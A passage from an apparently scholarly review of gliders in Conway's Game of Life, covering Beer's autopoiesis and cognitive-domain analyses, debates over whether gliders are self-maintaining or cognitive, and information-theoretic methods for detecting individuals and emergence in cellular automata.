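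The share of surroundings a glider survives also depends on which cells the modeller allows to vary. In his 2014 study, Beer kept everything beyond the inner ring dead and tried all 2^24 arrangements of that ring. One of the glider's two shapes survived 0.43% of them and the other 0.13%. All these figures are for a single step. One cannot multiply them to get the odds for ten steps, because if a glider has just passed through a sparse neighbourhood, the next few cells are probably sparse too.

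The calculation establishes a boundary between survival and destruction that no modeller chose as a threshold. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have a norm of its own, and this boundary is the closest thing to one that anyone has found in a glider. But the glider does nothing to stay on the side where it survives. Ezequiel Di Paolo has described adaptive organisms as able to distinguish moving towards the limits of their viability from moving away from them. Beer and colleagues point out that a glider is not sensitive to the outer ring, although the ring can determine whether it survives. They add that an organism can behave adaptively without sensing the limit itself, as long as it can sense something that reliably accompanies the limit.

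Gaul has since extended the whole method to other automata, including continuous ones.

### How gliders come and go on a random grid

Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, studied what happens to gliders in the surroundings they actually meet. He used a 100-by-100 grid with opposite edges joined, so a glider leaving on one side comes back on the other. Each cell started live with probability *p*. He tried values of *p* in steps of 0.01, with 10,000 random starts for each, and counted the gliders over time.

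A random grid may contain a few gliders by luck. A given spot holds one if five particular cells are live and 17 particular cells are dead, and there are 16 configurations, so the expected number of gliders per cell is

```
g(p) = 16 × p^5 × (1 − p)^17
```

This is largest when *p* is 5/22 (about 0.23), the proportion of live cells in a glider. Even then, a grid of 10,000 cells starts with only 1.2 gliders on average.

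Nearly all of these vanish at the first step. This is one case the equal-weight count describes well, because a random start with *p* = 0.5 makes every arrangement of cells equally likely. Almost every glider present after one step formed from live cells that were not a glider at the start.

For every later step Beer used simple bookkeeping:

```
gliders now = gliders before + gliders created − gliders destroyed
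```

He calculated the terms exactly for the first step. The state of a five-by-five patch depends on the seven-by-seven patch around it one step earlier, so he counted the seven-by-seven patches that lead to a glider and found more than 40 billion. He sorted them by their number of live cells, *k*, and weighted each by its probability, *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(49 − *k*). For later steps the patches are larger and exact counting soon takes too much computation, so he estimated the terms from random samples.

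For starting densities between about 0.2 and 0.6, the number of gliders climbs quickly until about step 60, then declines over several thousand steps until hardly any are left. For most of this time, gliders are created and destroyed at nearly equal rates, so a tiny difference between the two produces both the rise and the fall. Gliders persist indefinitely only in two narrow bands of starting density, one very low and one very high. In both, the grid comes close to dying out, leaving enough activity for gliders to form but so little debris that some never hit anything.

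Gliders are therefore common on a crowded grid because new ones keep forming, even though few last. Beer wonders whether it makes sense to ask about the origin of gliders as if it were a single event. His set-up makes extinction more likely than it would be for a small random patch on an endless empty plane, where a glider that escapes can travel forever. Because the edges of his grid are joined, a glider has to keep crossing the same debris.

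### Whether a glider makes its own parts

People were arguing about whether the glider is autopoietic well before Beer. Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, raised the matter in The Observer (1993), an electronic newsletter on autopoiesis. He asked what the structure, organisation and boundary of a block, a blinker and a glider are, and whether each is organisationally closed and autopoietic, but did not give his own opinions.

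In 1979, Varela distinguished Life from the grid model he had built with Maturana and Ricardo Uribe to illustrate autopoiesis. He said that Life was about reproduction and evolution and took self-maintenance for granted. McMullin replied in a later issue of The Observer that Conway's reasons for inventing Life don't determine what happens in it. If gliders fail to maintain themselves, the reason must be something about the grid.

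Two readers' answers in The Observer cover most of the range of views on whether patterns in Life are autopoietic. Conor Doherty thought that the blinker and the glider were autopoietic "informatically", but that the block was not, because it had no equivalent of metabolism and was "more like a rock". Randy Whitaker, who edited the newsletter, thought that none of the three was. He argued that the machine running the program, rather than the pattern, produces the pattern's components.

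McMullin tried to remove the computer from the argument by imagining a machine, which he called Twinkle, that would play Life without a program. It would consist of a million little boxes, each containing a few chips and a lamp and connected to its eight neighbours. In The Observer that October, he insisted that nobody could defend an answer to whether a glider on Twinkle is autopoietic without first describing the glider's organisation as formally as possible. He did not give an answer himself.

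Beer's network is such a description, so a sceptic can say which part of it is wrong. Whitaker's objection is correct if the components are the cells of the grid, because a glider never makes a cell. Beer instead treats the states of the cells as the components, and the glider's present states do bring about its next ones. They do so only through a rule that the glider did not make, but an objection on that ground would also rule out bacteria, which did not make the laws of chemistry or their own atoms.

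A weaker form of the objection is harder to answer. A bacterium has to work to keep from decaying, but a glider alone on an empty grid does not. Beer accepts this and says a more realistic physics would make such patterns depend on a supply from outside. As a first step, he forced chosen cells to be live or dead on a schedule and found patterns that need this support to exist. He also got a block to move by having it follow a permanently live cell that he shifted one place diagonally every fifth step.

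The boundary is a bigger problem. At each step, two of the glider's live cells die and become part of its border, but the other 15 border cells were already dead. A membrane wouldn't exist without the bacterium that makes it, whereas most of a glider's border cells would be dead even with no glider nearby. The border also doesn't keep much out, since a glider survives few arrangements of live cells next to it. Beer can reply that staying dead is a process like any other, and that the glider depends on the border cells doing it.

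An awkward consequence of that reply is that an empty stretch of grid also counts as a closed network of processes that keeps itself going. Each cell stays dead because its neighbours are dead, and in turn helps them stay dead. The empty stretch fails to be autopoietic only because it has no boundary, so the case for calling the glider autopoietic depends heavily on its boundary, which is the feature the glider does least to produce.

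### When a pattern ends, and which patterns qualify

Beer and colleagues admit that their viability result depends partly on the observer. They count a glider as destroyed as soon as anything disrupts its organisation, however slightly. If they instead counted a glider as surviving when it re-forms immediately afterwards, some of the fatal arrangements in their table would be harmless. Gaul gives the example of a block that gains two live cells in its border and is an ordinary block again one step later. Under the strict rule, the first block ended and another replaced it. Dennett's claim that some patterns avoid harm seemed to fit eaters well, but under the same rule an eater is destroyed the first time it consumes another pattern.

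Maturana and Varela would accept that an observer picks out the glider, because they held that a community of observers distinguishes things from their background. This is more of a problem for anyone who wants to treat the glider as an individual in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, which requires an agent to distinguish itself from its environment without an observer's help.

Riegl and Thill (2024), in *Autopoiesis meets mechanistic computation*, took the more lenient view and let a pattern recover. They asked whether the same thing can be both autopoietic and a computer, because supporters of Maturana and Varela have traditionally rejected the idea that minds compute. They tested this on a glider AND gate like the one in the previous section, built from Gosper's gun, its stream of gliders and an eater on a 56-by-63 grid.

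Riegl and Thill's program looks for groups of live cells with a dead border, records how each group turns into the next, and searches for repeating sequences. It counts a repeating network with a clear boundary as autopoietic. To find the parts that compute, Riegl and Thill ran a logic gate once for each of the four combinations of inputs and compared the runs. Parts that were the same in every run made up the gate's scaffold, and the rest were inputs, outputs or irrelevant.

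The glider, the eater and the gun each qualified as autopoietic, as did the larger system made up of the gun, the stream and the eater. The complete gate did not, because nothing in it regenerates the input and output gliders. Riegl and Thill conclude that the scaffold alone, without those gliders, is both computational and autopoietic. They warn that other computing machines might not qualify even without their inputs and outputs. This scaffold does because it restores itself after each calculation and stays that way until the next.

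A search for repetition will also pass every still life, since a still life repeats at every step. Riegl and Thill accept this for the block and report that Beer does too. They argue that the block only looks passive, because processes keep its cells live at each step. They are right about the processes, but Doherty's comparison with a rock is still partly justified, because if a block qualifies, so does nearly everything on a settled grid. Riegl and Thill themselves describe the debris of a random start as neither autopoietic nor computational, although it consists largely of blocks and blinkers. Perhaps they mean the debris as a whole. Beer argues that autopoietic patterns are so common in Life because many different grids collapse into the same few outcomes, so stable patterns form easily, whereas in the physical world even the simplest self-maintaining system takes a lot of work to make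 and maintain.

Turney (2021) takes the broad reading furthest, claiming in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* to have evolved autopoiesis. He used a program, Model-S, to breed small starting patterns called seeds. Seeds compete in pairs in the Immigration Game, a two-player version of Life, and the winners are more likely to reproduce. Two seeds can also fuse into one, which Turney compares to symbiosis. He then used apgsearch, the program with which enthusiasts classify ash, to identify the still lifes, oscillators and spaceships that the seeds left behind. Fitter seeds left more of these objects, and more kinds of them. Turney likens each object to a living cell, and the collection that grows from one seed to a multicellular organism.

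Seeds do evolve in Model-S, but the ash they leave counts as autopoietic only by definition. An earlier abstract of this work, *Evolution, Symbiosis, and Autopoiesis in the Game of Life*, calls ash an instance of autopoietic structure. Apgsearch identifies objects by their shape and how they repeat, without tracing which processes enable which. The correlation is also about what one would expect if vigorous seeds tend both to win contests and to leave a lot of debris. Random soups also leave blocks, blinkers and gliders without any selection, so selection changed only how many of these objects a seed produces and how varied they are. To show that autopoiesis itself had evolved, Turney would need to find patterns that maintain themselves in ways ordinary ash does not, for example by recovering from collisions that destroy a block.

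## What a glider can respond to, and whether that is cognition

Most arrangements of live cells next to a glider destroy it, but a few change its direction without destroying it. Maturana and Varela counted every interaction that a living thing survives as part of its cognitive domain, and held that all living things are therefore cognitive. In 2014 Beer worked out this domain in full for the glider. People can accept his account of how a glider responds to the cells around it and still disagree about whether to call those responses cognition.

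### Six classes of surroundings

Beer tried all 2^24 (16,777,216) ways to fill the 24 cells around each of the glider's two shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. The wedge is the starting shape drawn in the first section, and the rocket is what it becomes after one step.

The wedge survives 72,440 of the arrangements and the rocket survives 22,496. Beer sorted these by what happens to the glider and gave each class a colour:

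| Shape | What happens in one step | Arrangements | Beer's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Becomes a rocket and keeps its direction, as it would on an empty grid | 8,320 | Black |
| Wedge | Becomes its own mirror image and keeps its direction | 21,112 | Blue |
| Wedge | Becomes a rocket heading the opposite way | 8,192 | Brown |
| Wedge | Becomes the mirror image of that reversed rocket | 34,816 | Orange |
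| Rocket | Becomes a wedge and keeps its direction, as it would on an empty grid | 15,456 | Gray |
| Rocket | Stays a rocket and turns by 90 degrees | 7,040 | Green |

Only 1,148 arrangements are harmless to both the wedge and the rocket, and none of them changes either shape's course. Any arrangement that turns one shape destroys the other. So what happens to a glider depends on its state as well as its surroundings.

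Beer and colleagues later obtained the same six classes without trying all the arrangements, by deriving them from the glider's network of processes.

### A glider that turns back

Four live cells in the right places are enough to reverse a glider. They are marked o in the first drawing but are ordinary live cells like the others.

```
start          next step,      next step,      four steps
               without the     with the        after that
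               o cells         o cells
o . # . . o    . . . . . .     . . . . . .     . . # . . .
. . . # . .    . # . # . .     . . . # . .     . # # . . .
. # # # . o    . . # # . .     . . # # . .     . # . # . .
. . . . . o    . . # . . .     . . # . # .     . . . . . .
```

Cells are given as (row, column), counted from the top left of each drawing. The two results differ only at (2,2) and (4,5). On an empty grid, (2,2) would have three live neighbours and come alive, but the extra cell at (1,1) gives it a fourth, so it stays dead. The cell at (4,5) would have only one live neighbour, but the extra cells at (3,6) and (4,6) bring the count to three, so it comes alive. The last extra cell, at (1,6), keeps (2,5) from coming alive too. All four extra cells die because each has fewer than two live neighbours. This leaves a single glider on an empty grid, heading up and to the left instead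 of down and to the right, and it will continue that way forever.

If the extra cell at (4,6) is missing, the result is an R-pentomino instead of a glider.

This arrangement is one of 8,192 that cause this kind of reversal. Seven of the 24 surrounding cells must have particular values, and the six along the right-hand side must form one of four patterns. The other 11 can be anything, because they are too far from the reversed glider to affect it. That gives 4 × 2^11 = 8,192 arrangements. A single live cell or compact clump can destroy a glider, but Beer found that any change from its normal course requires live cells in at least two separate places around it, as in this example.

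### What the glider "knows"

On Maturana and Varela's account, a thing knows a feature of its surroundings if meeting that feature changes its structure without destroying it. Beer applies this literally, so the 16,683,428 arrangements that destroy both shapes are unknowable to a glider, and the other 93,788 are knowable. He compares the six classes to an *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal can perceive it. The classes follow from what the neighbouring cells must be for a glider to exist at the next step, and do not match anything like food or predators. Beer argues that they would not exist as categories if there were no gliders. He grants that this use of "cognitive" is controversial, and says that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

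The neutral phrase fits better. The wedge follows its normal course in 8,320 arrangements of the surrounding cells, one of which is empty space. A glider "knows" the other 8,319 only in the sense that they don't change its course.

Beer himself raises the further difficulty that the way a glider faces, and which mirror image it is, are facts about its position on the grid and are not part of its internal state. That state is only wedge or rocket, so the six classes shrink to four, because a wedge that becomes a rocket is in the same internal state whether it has gone straight on or turned back. Someone looking at the grid can easily see the reversal in the example above, but it makes no difference to the glider's internal state.

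### The lives a glider can lead

An experimenter who could reset the 24 surrounding cells at every step could drive a glider from any of its 16 configurations to any other in four steps or fewer. From a wedge, 208 sequences of classes are possible over five steps. On an ordinary grid, though, the surroundings also follow the rule of Life, and they and the glider disturb each other. Maturana and Varela call this history of mutual changes structural coupling.

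To measure its effect, Beer placed each of the 72,440 survivable arrangements around a wedge on an otherwise empty grid and then left the grid alone:

| Steps completed | Arrangements in which the glider still exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72,440 |
| 2 | 4,458 |
| 5 | 2,362 |
| More than 10 | 2,241 |

Only five of the 208 sequences ever occurred. After the second step, every surviving glider simply followed its normal course.

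Live cells further away can affect a glider at later steps, so studying it for longer means considering more of the surrounding cells. Predicting *n* steps for certain requires knowing the states of 4*n*² + 20*n* cells around the glider. For five steps that is 200 cells, which have about 10^60 possible arrangements. Beer could only sample the arrangements of two rings of surrounding cells. In one, the glider was reversed and went through several other changes before it disintegrated. In another, it left a block behind and travelled on undisturbed.

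In *Bittorio revisited* (2020), Beer drew one graph for the glider and another for its environment. The title refers to Bittorio, a ring of cells that Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch imagined dropping into a random soup of ones and zeros. In the glider's graph, each point is a configuration of the glider, and each arrow shows which surroundings turn it into another configuration. The environment's graph does the same for the rest of the grid, with arrows that depend on what the glider is doing. Neither graph alone determines what will happen, because the glider and its environment each affect what the other does next. A possible life for a glider is a path that both graphs allow. For small enough closed grids, Beer derived all of these lives and located them in the graph of every state the whole grid can be in.

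Because such a grid is finite and deterministic, it must eventually repeat a state. Every glider on it is therefore either destroyed or ends up repeating the same cycle of events forever, so none can keep having new experiences, even in the thinnest sense of the word.

For Maturana and Varela, two living things communicate when each disturbs the other and so changes what the other can do next. Two gliders alone on a grid cannot do this, because each touches the other on only one side and steering a glider takes live cells in separate places. Beer found a case in which two gliders with some extra live cells around them changed each other's course once, then travelled side by side with overlapping borders. After the first step, neither changed what the other did. The devices that enthusiasts use to redirect gliders don't count as examples either, because in every case Beer examined, the device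 destroyed the glider and made a new one a few steps later.

### The adaptivity objection

Maturana and Varela use "cognition" broadly enough to cover every self-maintaining system, with or without a nervous system. In this sense, a glider is cognitive if it maintains itself, and so is a block. Gaul points out that a block can respond to anything it survives only by remaining a block, whereas a glider can respond in several ways.

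Di Paolo objected in 2005 that self-maintenance alone provides only one norm, survival or destruction. Living things can also be tired or ill, which is worse than being well but better than being dead. To account for this, he added adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect, at least sometimes, whether it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and acts to move away from them. The bacterium *E. coli* seems to do this. It swims up a gradient of nutrients, and when the concentration is not rising, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction.

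A glider does not do this. After each step there is either a complete glider or none, so it can't be injured or run down. Of the 72,440 arrangements that a wedge survives for one step, 43,008 make it reverse direction. Only 4,458 of the 72,440 surviving gliders last a second step, so at most about one in ten of these reversals, which might look like recoiling from danger, gets the glider that far.

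Beer replied that a glider does more than survive or perish. He argued that its state after one encounter affects which later encounters it can survive, so different states implicitly amount to different valuations of its situation. He also held that ordinary dynamics can produce adaptive behaviour without a separate process to control it. That may be true of some systems, but the glider does not show it. A glider in its wedge form can survive about three times as many arrangements of surrounding cells as one in its rocket form, yet an undisturbed glider spends half its time as a rocket, however dangerous its surroundings are.

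Gaul goes further and rejects the definition. If one calculates a system's limits from its whole organisation, the calculation already includes everything the system might do to save itself, so no system can escape a death that the calculation predicts. Gaul concludes that Di Paolo must be treating part of the organism as a regulator and calculating the limits for the rest, a division that the observer chooses. This resembles the dispute over whether anything in a deterministic world avoids harm, and comparing different starting situations helps here too. *E. coli* placed in many different gradients will usually end up nearer the food, and an observer can establish this without dividing the bacterium into a regulator and the rest. One could make the same comparison for any pattern in Life.

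Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands argue in *Strange (mental) machines* (2025) that if an organism evaluates its situation by changing its structure, and each change has to be evaluated in turn, the evaluations never end. If a blind mechanism can do the evaluating, they ask why anyone should think a mind is involved. This is a serious problem for Di Paolo's larger claim that adaptivity gives an organism a meaningful world. It doesn't count against adaptivity as a description of behaviour, because a thermostat regulates temperature by a blind mechanism and needs no second thermostat to check it.

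### Degrees of cognition, memory and representation

The biologist Michael Levin treats cognition as a matter of degree. He thinks we should ask which methods work best for predicting and changing what a system does. We have to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but we can give a thermostat a new target, train a dog, or persuade a person. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues place Levin among researchers on minimal or "basal" cognition, who usually take no position on whether simple organisms have experiences.

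A glider belongs near the clock on Levin's scale, because turning it requires placing live cells in exactly the right positions and it has no target to reset. A thermostat has such a target, so it would rank higher. Maturana and Varela would instead rank the glider higher, because a thermostat does nothing to produce or maintain its own parts.

Other researchers require memory or learning for cognition. A glider's heading is a kind of record, since a reversed glider keeps its new direction until something else disturbs it. In Beer's experiment with an otherwise empty grid, the glider's state at any time was enough to identify the sequence of classes it had been through, but few sequences were possible. A glider has only 16 configurations, so it can carry at most four bits of information about its past.

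Even less of that information affects what the glider does next. If the same cells surround it in the same places relative to its body, its response depends only on whether it is a wedge or a rocket. It normally switches between the two at every step, but the blue and green classes make it miss a switch. So past encounters can affect its response to a given arrangement only through whether it has missed an odd or even number of switches. Its position and heading also affect what it will meet later, as they do for a thrown stone. Learning would require more, such as handling a repeated disturbance better than it did the first time.

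The strictest requirement is representation, which means that a system must contain something that stands for its surroundings. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues describe how much researchers who build on Maturana and Varela disagree about this. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that evaluating a situation or finding it meaningful requires representations, and that simple organisms have none. In their view, such organisms just vary with their environment in ways that evolution has shaped, somewhat as tree rings vary with the weather. Mario Villalobos and others hold that human observers read even the appearance of goal-directedness into simple organisms. A glider's heading varies with its surroundings much as tree rings do, although evolution has not shaped how gliders respond.

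### Measuring self-determination

In *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), Rodriguez-Vergara tried to measure how far a pattern determines its own next state. "Proto-cognitive" describes properties that come before life and are necessary for cognition but do not amount to it. Barandiaran and colleagues had looked for agency in how a system changes its interaction with the world. Rodriguez-Vergara asked only whether a system has more influence than its environment on the system's next state, holding that deliberately changing the environment would already require representation or experience.

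A single cell illustrates the idea. Its eight neighbours can be arranged in 256 ways:

| Live neighbours | Arrangements | If the cell is dead | If the cell is live | Does its own state matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | Stays dead | Stays live | Yes |
| 3 | 56 | Comes alive | Stays live | No |
| Any other number | 172 | Stays dead | Dies | No |

According to the study, the environment underdetermines the result in the 28 arrangements where the cell's own state matters, which are those with exactly two live neighbours. The study measures this by entropy, which is higher when the outcome is less certain. The entropy is one bit in these arrangements, the maximum for two outcomes, and zero in all others.

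The study then enumerated between 2^20 and 2^24 arrangements of the surroundings for each of several patterns, and checked whether a different pattern in the same surroundings would have made a different transition. For one of the glider's two steps, such an alternative existed in only 32 of 32,800 cases, giving an entropy of about 0.01 bits. For the other step, the entropy was about 0.07 bits. On this measure, the surroundings determine almost everything a glider does. But the result depends heavily on which alternatives are compared, and when a glider is alone on an empty grid, only its own cells determine what comes next.

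A pattern's influence on itself exceeded that of its surroundings in only one transition, in which a pattern shaped like the L piece in Tetris became a blinker. (Judging by the study's own definitions, the inequality it prints for this is the wrong way round.) This is an awkward example of self-determination, because the L shape does not survive the transition and lasts only one step even on an empty grid.

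*Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* concludes that self-determination is necessary for agency but not sufficient. Its experiment supports the claim that self-determination is not sufficient, since nobody would say that the L shape chooses to become a blinker. The paper assumed from the start that it is necessary, by describing agency as a system's capacity to determine its own behaviour to some extent. The paper also acknowledges a tension in its idea, because the more completely a system's mechanisms fix its next state, the less room they seem to leave for a decision.

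### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of the dispute disappears if the requirements are listed separately and applied to the same three things:

| Requirement | Block | Glider | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives some disturbances | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survives them in more than one way | No | Yes | Yes |
| Past encounters affect later responses | No | By one bit | Yes |
| Acts to stay away from its limits | No | No | Yes |
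| Represents its surroundings | No | No | Disputed |

Most of these entries are factual, and anyone can check the ones for the block and the glider by running the rule. Which row marks the beginning of cognition depends on how cognition is defined. Maturana and Varela choose the first row and Di Paolo the fourth, and no further experiment on gliders could show that either is wrong. The dispute over *E. coli* in the last row is also partly about definitions, since it depends on what counts as a representation. Gaul accepts others using "cognition" more strictly, provided they recognise that a self-maintaining system's behaviour goes together with a perspective on its surroundings, and that this link is continuous from cells to humans.

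That proviso is also partly about words, because "perspective" here means only that a system's responses sort its surroundings into classes, as a glider's do. Whether anyone can work out such classes for a bacterium from its organisation is a factual question. The method has worked for gliders and for patterns in some related automata, but nobody has yet derived a bacterium's behaviour this way. Whether any pattern in a cellular automaton acts to stay away from its limits is also a factual question. The glider does not, but it is a poor test case because it survives so few encounters. Some patterns under other rules survive many more kinds of collision.

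## Finding gliders by calculation instead of by eye

All the work on gliders described so far begins with a glider that somebody has already recognised. Beer chose the glider first and then derived its network of processes. Dennett's compression test determines whether a pattern exists in data but offers no method for finding it. If an agent has to be an individual whether or not anyone is watching, as Barandiaran and colleagues require, then somebody who had never heard of gliders should be able to find them from the states of the cells alone. *Emergence* (2025), a review of work from physics to sociology, names two main challenges in studying emergence in terms of cause and effect: defining it in numbers and identifying it in data.

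Most attempts use mutual information, I(X;Y), the average number of bits that knowing X saves in describing Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent. Life is a good place to try these methods because people already know which patterns it contains. The block is again a useful comparison.

### Why a fixed boundary fails

The simplest way to pick out an agent, dividing the grid once into agent and environment, fails for gliders. *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, by Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, gives three reasons why it fails for living things. The same reasons apply to gliders. An organism exchanges matter with its surroundings, so a fixed list of particles soon stops describing it. It moves, so a fixed region of space soon no longer contains it. And if history had gone differently, the organism would have been somewhere else or would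 not have existed, so no single division is right for every history.

A boundary that moves with the glider seems to be the obvious remedy. But Biehl, in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, points out that the state of the grid does not always determine the state of "the" glider. Here is a case of the kind he describes:

```
. # . . . . .
. . # . . . .
# # # . . . .
. . . . . . .
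. . . . . . .
. . . . # . #
. . . . . # #
. . . . . # .
```

Both gliders are heading down and to the right. In 16 steps the upper one will move four cells along the diagonal, and the 17th step will give it the shape and position that the lower one has now. Suppose a function takes the state of the whole grid and returns the state of one particular glider. To follow the upper glider, it has to pick out that glider in both positions. This grid has a glider in each position, so the function would have to give two answers at once. The gliders' histories are needed to tell which one is which.

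Biehl thinks this matters for AI safety because proving something about how AI systems and living things will interact requires a formal model of both. Like gliders, both come into existence, move and break.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, start from a division and ask how good it is. They call the proposed individual the system, S, and everything else the environment, E. Their three main measures are:

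```
A*  =  I(S next ; S now)            organismal individuality
A   =  I(S next ; S now | E now)    colonial individuality
nC  =  I(S next ; E now | S now)    environmental determination
```

The upright bar means that whatever follows it is already known. Krakauer and colleagues try the measures on a system and an environment with two states each, and vary what the system's next state depends on. If the environment is random, the extreme cases come out as follows, in bits:

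| The system's next state depends on | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own present state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The environment's present state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the two present states match | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They connect the last kind of case with microbes, which persist through constant interaction with their surroundings.

For a single cell in Life, the same calculation gives an A* of 0.011 bits, an A of 0.109 and an nC of 0.835, if every cell on the grid is equally likely to be live or dead. By these measures a single cell is hardly an individual, which seems right.

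Krakauer and colleagues show that A* and A never fall as the system expands to include more of its environment, so the whole grid scores at least as high as anything on it. Finding a boundary would therefore require a penalty for size. They leave that penalty unspecified because they wanted to describe forms of individuality, not to find the best division between system and environment.

Still lifes also score too well. If a patch of an otherwise empty grid holds a block half the time and nothing the other half, its next state is always the same as its present one, so A* is 1 bit and nC is zero, a perfect score. A patch that a glider crosses scores worse, because the glider comes in from the environment. An earlier version of the theory let the boundary change from step to step, which handles movement. But as Biehl and colleagues object, mutual information is an average over all histories,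 so the boundary at any given step would still have to be the same for every starting grid.

### Patterns that are likelier than their parts

Biehl and colleagues therefore gave up dividing the grid. They work with space-time patterns, as Beer did. Such a pattern is any selection of cells at particular steps, together with their states, so a glider's whole life is one pattern. They then compare how often the whole pattern occurs with how often it would occur if its parts were independent:

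```
evidence = log [ p(whole) / ( p(part 1) × p(part 2) × ... ) ]
```

A pattern is "integrated" if this number is positive for every way of cutting it into parts. The probabilities come from running the rule on all starting grids. The calculation is done for one particular pattern rather than averaged over histories, so different starting grids can contain different individuals in different places.

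The smallest example is one cell at two successive steps. If the starting grid is random, with half its cells live, the probabilities are:

| Cell now, then next | Actual probability | If the steps were independent | Evidence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, live | 84/512 | 70/512 | +0.26 |
| Live, dead | 172/512 | 186/512 | −0.11 |
| Dead, live | 56/512 | 70/512 | −0.32 |
| Dead, dead | 200/512 | 186/512 | +0.10 |

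There is only one way to cut such a pattern in two, so the first and last rows are integrated. A cell counts whether it stays live or stays dead.

Biehl and colleagues want their measure to cover rocks and crystals as well as bacteria, and plan to sort the agents from the rest afterwards. They expect living things to score higher in one respect, because half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one, whereas half a rock is still a rock, and small rocks are common. The same contrast exists in Life, up to a point, since a block recovers from the loss of any one cell and a glider may not.

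They ran their experiments on a four-by-four grid with joined edges and examined steps 8, 9 and 10. Checking every way of cutting up a pattern was too much work, so they tested only the cut into single cells. A pattern must pass this test to be integrated, but passing does not prove that it is.

In the first experiment, each pattern covered the entire grid. The blank grid scored 4.9, and the two best patterns scored 81.9 and 85.4. Many starting patterns on so small a grid end up blank, so it is unsurprising to find one dead cell, or 16, at step 8. The paper acknowledges that counting live cells would also have separated the blank grid from the others.

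For the second, they took a run that contained a moving pattern and searched for the best set of 14 cells at each step. The scores ranged from 32.5 to 54.4, and the best set changed as the live cells moved. They wanted this result most because it suggests that the measure can follow a moving pattern.

Finally, they shifted the starting grid down by one cell. The old choice of cells now scored 39.8, while the same choice shifted down scored 54.4 again. They offer this as evidence that the measure works for different histories. But the second score had to be the same, because every position on a grid with joined edges is equivalent.

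None of this found a glider, because a glider with its border is five cells across and doesn't fit on the grid. Biehl and colleagues had hoped to pick out familiar patterns such as the blinker, but they call the results inconclusive. Larger grids quickly become impractical, because a four-by-four grid has 65,536 states, a five-by-five grid over 33 million and a six-by-six grid about 69 billion. Biehl developed the idea further in a thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), which contrasts it with Beer's approach. Beer looked for an organisation that recurs, and had to choose what counts as recurring. Biehl's criterion avoids those choices by evaluating a complete space-time pattern, but it needs far more computation.

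In *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018), Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér used a measure closer to Dennett's compression test. They estimated how likely a small random program is to print a given pattern, and counted a pattern as simple if many programs print it. Among the 100 most common pieces of ash, simpler patterns tended to be more frequent. They also tracked a glider for 11 steps, and the measure alternated between two values as the glider changed shape. But they used a four-by-four window that moved with the glider, so they had to know where it was.

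### Gliders as signals

A different approach is to look for information on the move. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, calculated how much a neighbouring cell adds to what a cell's own past already reveals about its next state:

```
                             p(next state | own past, neighbour)
local transfer entropy = log -----------------------------------
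                             p(next state | own past)
```

In a stricter version, the cell's other neighbours are also known on both lines. Lizier and colleagues tested this on automata with a single row of cells, including Rule 110, which also has gliders. After letting the rows settle, they ran 10,000 cells for 600 steps and estimated the probabilities by counting.

At one point in a Rule 110 glider, a cell's last six states and its right-hand neighbour gave the cell's actual next state a probability of only 0.038. Adding the left-hand neighbour made that state certain, so the information transferred from that neighbour was the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.038, or 4.7 bits. At a similar point in the repeating background, the probability was already 0.96, so the neighbour added only 0.057 bits. In plots by Lizier and colleagues, the gliders stand out as dark lines on a light background. They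 present this as the first quantitative evidence for the old idea that gliders are the main carriers of information in cellular automata.

The result depends on how many of a cell's past states the calculation includes. With one past state, gliders were no clearer than in a plain picture of the cells, but with six they stood out. With 16, mainly their leading edges remained, and a "glider" that repeats without moving vanished, because its cells' own past was enough to predict them. By the same reasoning, a block in Life would score about zero, so this method separates gliders from still lifes. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) reports that stationary patterns and the background show up instead on a measure of information storage, and collisions on a measure of information modification.

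But the method only detects travel. In Rule 18, irregular boundaries between two regions of background score as high as gliders do, and nobody considers them self-maintaining individuals. Lizier and colleagues call gliders "information transfer agents", using "agent" to mean a carrier, like a courier. The output is a map with one value for each cell at each step, so someone still has to decide which points belong to one object. At the most accurate setting, most of the glider's body is missing from the map.

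Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, worked on Life itself. His basic measure is how narrowly an outcome restricts what could have led to it:

```
effective information = log2 ( possible inputs / inputs that lead to this outcome )
```

Balduzzi put a glider in a three-by-three square and calculated how much another such square, 20 steps earlier, affected it, assuming the rest of the grid was empty. He repeated this with the earlier square in different positions. The measure peaked when the earlier square lay on the glider's path. He compares the search to focusing a camera.

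Balduzzi's next experiment comes closer to discovering gliders. A three-by-three square has 512 possible arrangements of live and dead cells. He grouped the arrangements that had the same effect on a second square some distance away along the diagonal. As he moved the squares further apart, the number of groups fell to five. Four were the stages of a glider, and the fifth contained every arrangement that, like a blank square, had no effect on the second square.

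This calculation identifies the glider's four stages without using any description of their shapes. A block goes into the fifth group because it sends no signal. But Balduzzi did build in one important fact about gliders, which is their speed. When the squares were *n* cells apart, he compared them 4*n* steps apart. He also kept the space between them empty. In effect, he asked which small patterns can send a signal across that gap at that speed, and only gliders can.

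### A measure of emergence

In Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, the question is whether a large-scale feature of a system helps predict the future in a way that no single part does. Calling the feature V and the cells X1, X2 and so on, their practical test is:

```
Ψ = I(V now ; V later) − [ I(X1 now ; V later) + I(X2 now ; V later) + ... ]
```

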